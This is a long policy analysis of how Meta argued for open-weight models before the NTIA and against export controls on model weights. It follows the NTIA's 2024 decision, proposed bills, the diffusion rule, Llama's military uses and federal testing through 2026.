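Outsiders can do some tests without weights. In 2023 more than 2,500 hackers tested Llama 2 at the DEF CON security conference, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Deeper tests require the weights, and the NTIA largely agreed with Meta on this point. It said that access to weights was necessary for most useful testing of foundation models, but not sufficient for exhaustive testing.

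### Compute, uses and "hard law"

Meta called training compute a poor proxy for risk. Computing gets cheaper, and people can adapt a small model to a dangerous task with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The NTIA had a good example in Meta's own models. The smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks, though only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition.

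DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, is stronger evidence for Meta. It came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, although pre-training its base model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the 10^26 threshold. A regulator that looked only at models above the threshold would have missed it. Compute can still be a useful rough guide to which models to examine, which is how the NTIA wanted to use it.

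Meta wanted rules to focus on how people use AI and to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the companies that adapt or deploy it, and the end users. This approach works well for a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, because regulators can identify the bank and already supervise it, but less well for an anonymous criminal with a downloaded copy, because authorities can usually act only after the harm, if at all.

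Meta also asked the government not to make "hard law" yet. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its US AI Safety Institute to agree on risks and tests first. Otherwise, Meta argued, mandatory tests would lock in unreliable measures that would soon be out of date. That was a fair concern in 2024, when developers had few agreed ways to measure dangerous capabilities. But Meta did not say how good the standards had to be before binding rules became acceptable, so a company could make the same argument for years.

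### What Meta conceded

In its submission, Meta admitted that safety problems are often harder to fix in open models, because the developer cannot issue a patch as it would for ordinary software. It also said that a determined, well-resourced actor could overcome any technical method it knew of for regaining control of released weights. It acknowledged that a sophisticated developer could remove safeguards, although researchers had already shown that this could be done cheaply.

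Johns Hopkins' Center for Health Security gave the NTIA a worrying example of this loss of control. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a biological design model, others had adapted it using data on a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final".

Meta also said that developers should not open every model, and that they might give researchers early access to very advanced ones. It had limited access to Audiobox, which generates speech and sound, because people could use it to impersonate others. It had also not opened a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta added that release might not make business sense, since training a next-generation model could cost more than $1 billion within a few years. In 2026 Meta kept its best models closed, as it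 had told the government it might.

These admissions make Meta's position more credible, but they also support the case for government review before release. Meta proposed instead that developers test their models carefully and then decide for themselves whether to release them.

### What the NTIA decided

In a report published on 30 July 2024, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of model weights "at this time". The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and said that a ban would make it harder to collect that evidence.

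The NTIA instead proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if necessary. Officials would encourage audits and, where appropriate and lawful, require them. They would also decide which models needed testing before anyone released their weights. The agency was especially interested in the best closed models, because open ones would probably have similar abilities within months or years.

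The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time officials have to respond before a capability appears in an open model. Meta had told the agency that no general estimate of this time was possible, but it seems to have partly misread the question, since some of its answer was about how customers deploy Llama. Other commenters did give estimates: the Center for AI Policy said about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. The NTIA recommended that the government keep measuring it.

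The report left the triggers for restrictions to be set later. For each risk, the responsible agency would choose indicators, a threshold for each and possible responses. The government would consider acting once an indicator reached its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Its options included restricting weights, requiring a licence before release, and controlling something other than the model, such as dangerous materials.

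An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. It compares how much scientific training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily they could buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials that a specialist supplier sold without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. The NTIA presented this as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

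The first seven rows of the table are the recommendations at the end of Meta's submission. The last two are requests Meta made elsewhere in the document.

| Meta's request | NTIA's position |
| --- | --- |
| Minimise restrictions on open models | No restrictions for now, but kept them as an option, including licences |
| Weigh benefits against marginal risks, and focus on responsible development of all models | Adopted marginal risk; wanted to monitor open and closed models |
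| Fund the work under the executive order, especially the US AI Safety Institute | Wanted more federal staff and expertise; expected the institute to test leading models |
| Speed up the institute's work and its cooperation with foreign counterparts | Supported international cooperation on standards |
| Support bipartisan AI legislation based on common standards | Did not recommend a bill |
| Make responsible open source central to foreign and trade policy | Supported diplomacy to spread the benefits of open models |
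| Protect US companies from discrimination and forced technology transfer abroad | No matching recommendation |
| Do not require particular tests yet | Wanted criteria for testing before release, and compulsory audits where appropriate |
| Do not treat training compute as a measure of risk | Kept it as a first filter, alongside other factors |

The NTIA decided against immediate restrictions, which was the result Meta most wanted, but it was much more willing than Meta to require audits and to consider licences later. The agency's publicity emphasised the part of the decision that favoured Meta. In its press release, the agency spoke of "embracing openness" (NTIA, 2024), although the title of the accompanying fact sheet gave equal place to monitoring (NTIA, 2024).

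### How much did Meta's comment matter?

The citations do not suggest that Meta had an unusual influence on the report. The first 167 of its 286 endnotes cover most of the discussion of risks and benefits. In those notes the NTIA cited these commenters as follows:

| Commenter | Endnotes citing its comment |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 4 |
| American Civil Liberties Union and partners | 4 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 3 |
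| Open Technology Institute | 3 |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 3 |
| Meta | 2 |
| Google | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 |

Two notes in the NTIA's report mention Meta's comment. One quotes it on marginal risk, along with 16 other comments making much the same point. The other presents Meta as disagreeing with those who had estimated the delay between closed and open models, a question on which the agency disagreed with Meta. When the NTIA defined marginal risk for its chapter on social harms, it quoted a paper by Kapoor and colleagues directly. Meta had used the same paper, so the shared language is weak evidence that the agency took the idea from Meta.

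The agency was already sympathetic to open models before Meta replied. In its February notice in the Federal Register, it wrote that they could help small businesses and scientists, promote competition and allow more outside oversight. Meta was not alone in liking the result. The Open Technology Institute, which is part of the think tank New America and does not sell AI models, welcomed the agency's broad approach in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024).

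Still, counting citations could understate Meta's influence. The NTIA held public events and spoke to outside experts, and some of the other commenters had ties to Meta. One was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose board vice-chair, Joelle Pineau, was a Meta vice-president. Meta repeatedly urged the agency to use that group's guidance on releasing models. Stronger evidence of influence would be a change between drafts after a meeting with Meta, or an argument in the report that only Meta had made. Meta and the agency agreed on the main decision, but without such evidence, that doesn't show that Meta caused it.

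### Federal testing in 2026

The US AI Safety Institute, which Meta had wanted the government to fund, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024.

By June 2026 Meta had still not signed a review agreement. The Trump administration was pressing the company to let the government examine its models' abilities and vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cited a New York Times report based on four people. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the lone holdout among major US developers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to share their models, while Meta was still in what Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight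 as defense conflict escalates*, described as tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. Meta does not seem to have refused outright, since the title of Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026) apparently quotes the company.

This did not directly breach what Meta had said in 2024. Meta had never promised the NTIA that it would hand over its own models, and its recommendations opposed mandatory access for foreign governments. The talks may have stalled over an ordinary issue such as confidentiality. But Meta had also said that the government's work on testing would help companies decide "how and whether" to release certain models. Although it supported the testing body in principle, it was the last of the large developers to agree terms with it.

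In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is unclear whether Meta had signed an agreement with CAISI by October, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, or has signed one since.

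## How did Meta oppose export controls on model weights?

Meta argued in public that restricting the export of open weights would hurt the United States and help its competitors, though Meta never needed an export licence to publish Llama. There is much less evidence of what it did about particular proposals. One of its outside lobbyists reported working on the bill that most threatened Llama, and Meta does not appear to have taken a public position on the other proposals.

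### Why posting a file can be an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* counts any transmission out of the United States as an export. If Meta puts weights on a public website and someone in Beijing downloads them, the file has left the country. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups warned Congress that releasing a model online would therefore count as an export.

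Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software is usually exempt from the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. Programmers rely on this exemption when they put ordinary open-source code online without asking the government.

It is less clear that Llama qualifies for the exemption. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asserts that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. The ACLU and its co-signatories were less sure, because some developers restrict how people may use their models. Meta's licences let people redistribute Llama, which favours the exemption, but each new recipient must accept Meta's restrictions. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence fits the rule more easily.

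The exemption is also only a regulation, so Commerce can narrow it, and it already has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the export rules unless its source code is public and meets further conditions. The rules also cover files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even when those files are freely available online. Officials could write a similar exception for powerful model weights, but it would have to block a release beforehand, because a licence requirement cannot recall copies already abroad.

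### Encryption, free speech and foreign rivals

In its 2024 submission to the NTIA, Meta compared limits on open models to the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which it said had been counterproductive. The history supports Meta's claim. In the 1990s, American companies could give domestic users browsers with 128-bit keys but generally had to ship 40-bit versions abroad. In 1995, a researcher in France broke one of the weaker keys in eight days. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000, but some software still supported weak keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit that support.

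The comparison with AI is only partly fair. Encryption mostly protects the person using it, so weakening it hurt ordinary users, whereas a capable model can help an attacker as much as a defender. The government also kept some encryption controls. BIS still treats it as an export to post some encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach, unless the publisher takes precautions or meets the conditions for public code. Open-source encryption has flourished despite these controls, so a narrow control need not do the damage that the broad one did.

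Meta made its free-speech argument in a single sentence that cited no cases. It said the US government had "historically taken the view" that the First Amendment protects certain software, which should therefore be free of restrictions. This nearly reverses the roles in the main encryption cases, where the government defended its export rules and judges found that code could be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

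Weights have a less certain claim to First Amendment protection than source code. The ACLU's letter acknowledged law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve only as instructions for a machine. Even if the First Amendment protected weights, it would not rule out every export control. The groups expected courts to require evidence of real harm and a rule narrowly aimed at it, and they noted that courts had upheld limits on exporting technical data about munitions. The First Amendment is therefore a much stronger objection to a vague control on "dangerous AI" than to a narrow one on a model that demonstrably helps people build weapons.

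Meta's main argument was that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would supply models that might not reflect American values. It cited models from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, which their developers claimed matched or beat some of OpenAI's or Meta's. It also pointed to the 5G mobile standard. US restrictions on Huawei had left American companies unsure whether they could attend technical meetings with the Chinese firm, and Meta said this had helped Huawei dominate the market. The confusion was real, and BIS now exempts much standards work from its rules. But Huawei was already a leading maker of network equipment before the restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain much of its market position.

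An obvious objection to open release is that it gives rivals the technology for free. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* reported a claim by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading Chinese lab, that most Chinese models were built using Llama. The lab considered this dependence a problem for China. Meta's critics could cite the claim as proof that Meta was subsidising Chinese developers, while Meta could use it to argue that American technology was becoming the standard.

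"Built using Llama" can also mean copying the model's architecture without using its weights. The Chinese start-up 01.AI faced a backlash in 2023 when engineers noticed how closely its Yi-34B model followed Llama. The company had copied Llama's architecture, which Meta had described in a paper, but trained its own weights, so a control on exporting weights would not have prevented the copying.

Much of this dispute depends on whether a Chinese developer could get an equally good model elsewhere. Llama 2 had few open competitors in 2023, so withholding it would have hindered Chinese developers. After DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open models, withholding Llama would have had much less effect.

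### The ENFORCE Act

The most serious threat to Llama was the ENFORCE Act, which Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced on 8 May 2024 with one other Republican and two Democrats. According to the text in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), the bill would have let the president require a licence to export a "covered" AI system, including its weights.

The interim definition largely followed the one for dual-use models in Biden's 2023 order, but set no minimum size. It covered any system that someone could foreseeably modify to threaten national security. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so Llama fitted this definition more easily than an equally capable closed model. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

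Two less conspicuous provisions of the bill also mattered for open weights. The licensing power covered items "not subject to control" under the existing export statute, which might have let officials regulate published models. The bill also amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which presidents impose sanctions. That law protects exports of "informational materials" unless certain export controls apply to them, but the exception still cited an export statute that Congress had repealed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) described the change as an update to that reference. Reuters reported that the change would remove obstacles to regulating open-source AI. Both descriptions are right, because the update would have let controls under the current statute override the protection.

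McCaul told his colleagues on 22 May that the bill would let BIS control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The committee then approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). But the bill as introduced had no exemption for open models. The Register could not find one after the vote either, and noted that models such as Llama 2 arguably met the bill's definition of a covered system. The bill allowed controls without requiring them, so McCaul may have been describing how he expected officials to use the power. In that case, Llama's legal position would have depended on who was running the Commerce Department.

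The ACLU and its allies asked Congress to tell BIS that the exemption for published software covers open AI systems. It is not known what Meta asked for, and the entry in Stewart Jeffries's report is the only known record of its lobbying on the bill. Meta is very unlikely to have wanted the bill to pass unchanged. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists no action after the committee vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

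### The diffusion rule and Hawley's bill

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework mainly concerned AI chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for some trusted recipients. The bureau said it would not require a licence for open-weight models, and cited the NTIA's report.

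The exemption for open weights was odd because BIS justified the control partly by warning that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, and publishing weights has the same effect without theft. The exemption is easier to defend as a judgement that no open model of the time was dangerous enough to restrict.

The rule also tied controls on closed models to progress in open ones. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control started at 10^26 training operations but exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when an equally good one is free. A strong enough release by Meta could therefore have freed some of its competitors' closed models from control.

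A company that took an open model and trained it further in private could come under the rule only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the model's total, whichever was higher. For a model with a total of 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25. A business adapting Llama to answer customers' questions would have used far fewer operations than that.

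Llama would have needed no licence. If anything, this part of the rule favoured Meta, because closed developers would have faced licensing requirements when storing their best weights in foreign data centres. Meta does not appear to have commented publicly on this part of the rule, and its lobbying reports are too vague to show whether it lobbied on it.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the administration told officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to formally rescind and replace it. Wording from the control on weights was still in the published regulations in April 2026, so closed developers relied on a promise of non-enforcement for at least eleven months.

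Senator Josh Hawley wanted a much broader break with China. On 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success caused American technology shares to fall sharply, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned exports of AI technology to China, imports of Chinese AI technology and joint research with many Chinese institutions. The bill had no clear exception for published models, so it was uncertain whether Meta would have committed a crime by leaving Llama online for Chinese users to download. Blocking Chinese internet addresses would have been a weak defence, because anyone elsewhere could forward a copy.

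But the import ban might have helped Meta by keeping Chinese open models out of its home market. Meta does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, which has not become law.

### Llama in two militaries

The argument about rivals gained a concrete example on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military use. The researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, called the model ChatBIT and intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. In a separate paper, researchers at a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 for work on electronic warfare.

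Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its rules. This was true, but Meta had little prospect of enforcing a licence against the Chinese army. Its better argument was that the role of one outdated American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The paper is good evidence that Chinese military researchers used Llama, but not that it gave them anything important. The model was small, and the researchers had adapted it with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They claimed about 90% of GPT-4's performance without explaining how they had measured it.

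Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its ban on military use. Its partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. Meta is unlikely to have recruited more than a dozen companies over a weekend, so it probably started before the Reuters report, although the timing made the announcement look like a response. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, added Llama to its approved AI tools.

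In its submission to the NTIA, Meta had already stressed the government's use of open AI. An agency can run a downloaded model on its own computers, which suits classified work. But several of Meta's examples were weak. They included a set of medical scans from the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's use of Google's TensorFlow, a toolkit for building models, neither of which is an open foundation model.

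Hawley returned to the subject on 9 April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams testified to the Senate subcommittee he chaired. A former director of global public policy at Facebook, she accused the company of briefing Chinese officials on AI from 2015, while it was trying to enter the Chinese market. She said that Llama had contributed significantly to Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and directly linked the briefings to the military use that Reuters had found. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", and said that it did not operate its services in China.

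Her evidence about the briefings is stronger than her claims about Llama, because she left the company in 2017, six years before the first Llama model. The DeepSeek claim has some support. DeepSeek's early models largely followed Llama's design, and in January 2025 it released two small versions of R1 that it had made by training Llama models on R1's answers. But the main R1 model was built on DeepSeek's own base model. As for the straight line, the Chinese military researchers did not need a 2015 briefing to get Llama, because they could download it like anyone else.

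### The AI Action Plan

By then the White House had asked for suggestions for a national AI plan. In its March 2025 response, Meta again presented American open-source models as a way to beat China. It also asked the government to declare that training on publicly available data is fair use under copyright law.

The plan, published on 23 July 2025, contained much of what Meta wanted on open models. It said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, which was close to what Meta had told the NTIA. It left the decision to release weights to the developer and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The practical measures were modest, such as better access to computing for researchers and start-ups and help for small businesses adopting open models. The administration wanted to tighten controls on chips but export American models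 to allies, and it proposed no export licences for open weights. The plan did not take up the copyright request.

### Closed models under control, open ones exempt

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against a leading American model for the first time, and the model was closed. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off the models for everyone in response. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asked whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

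Commerce had not needed the ENFORCE Act to extend export controls to advanced AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two existing grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule that lets BIS inform a company by letter that particular exports require a licence. BIS could have used such a letter against a Llama model only before its release, when the exemption for published software did not yet apply.

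The episode also showed an advantage of open weights. A foreign company that had built its products on Anthropic's models lost access to them overnight, but a downloaded Llama model would have kept working. For a government worried about who uses a model, this inability to cut off access is the main reason to be wary of open release.

On 24 July Meta and 24 other companies and organisations signed a public letter defending open weights. The first signatories, listed in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also included Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle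 competition or push innovation overseas. They also defended distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is striking because its chief executive had first proposed licences in 2023, but the letter does not commit anyone to releasing anything. It also does not name a bill or mention export controls, so a company could sign it and still favour restricting an exceptionally dangerous model.

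Federal policy already favoured open models when Zuckerberg asked the government, in his August essay, to lower the regulatory obstacles to them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models covered only closed ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI. Tech Brew suggested that officials wanted an answer to the many cheap and increasingly capable Chinese models. Another reason it gave for excluding open models was that a safety review means little if anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards.

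In mid-August 2026 the rule on published software still had exceptions only for encryption and gun files, not for model weights. Two months later Meta released Muse Spark Open worldwide, calling it the most capable open-weight model from the United States. The words "from the United States" are awkward for Meta's argument about a vacuum. Chinese developers had taken much of the market for open models even though the United States had not banned releasing such models, while Meta and its American competitors were choosing to keep their best models closed.
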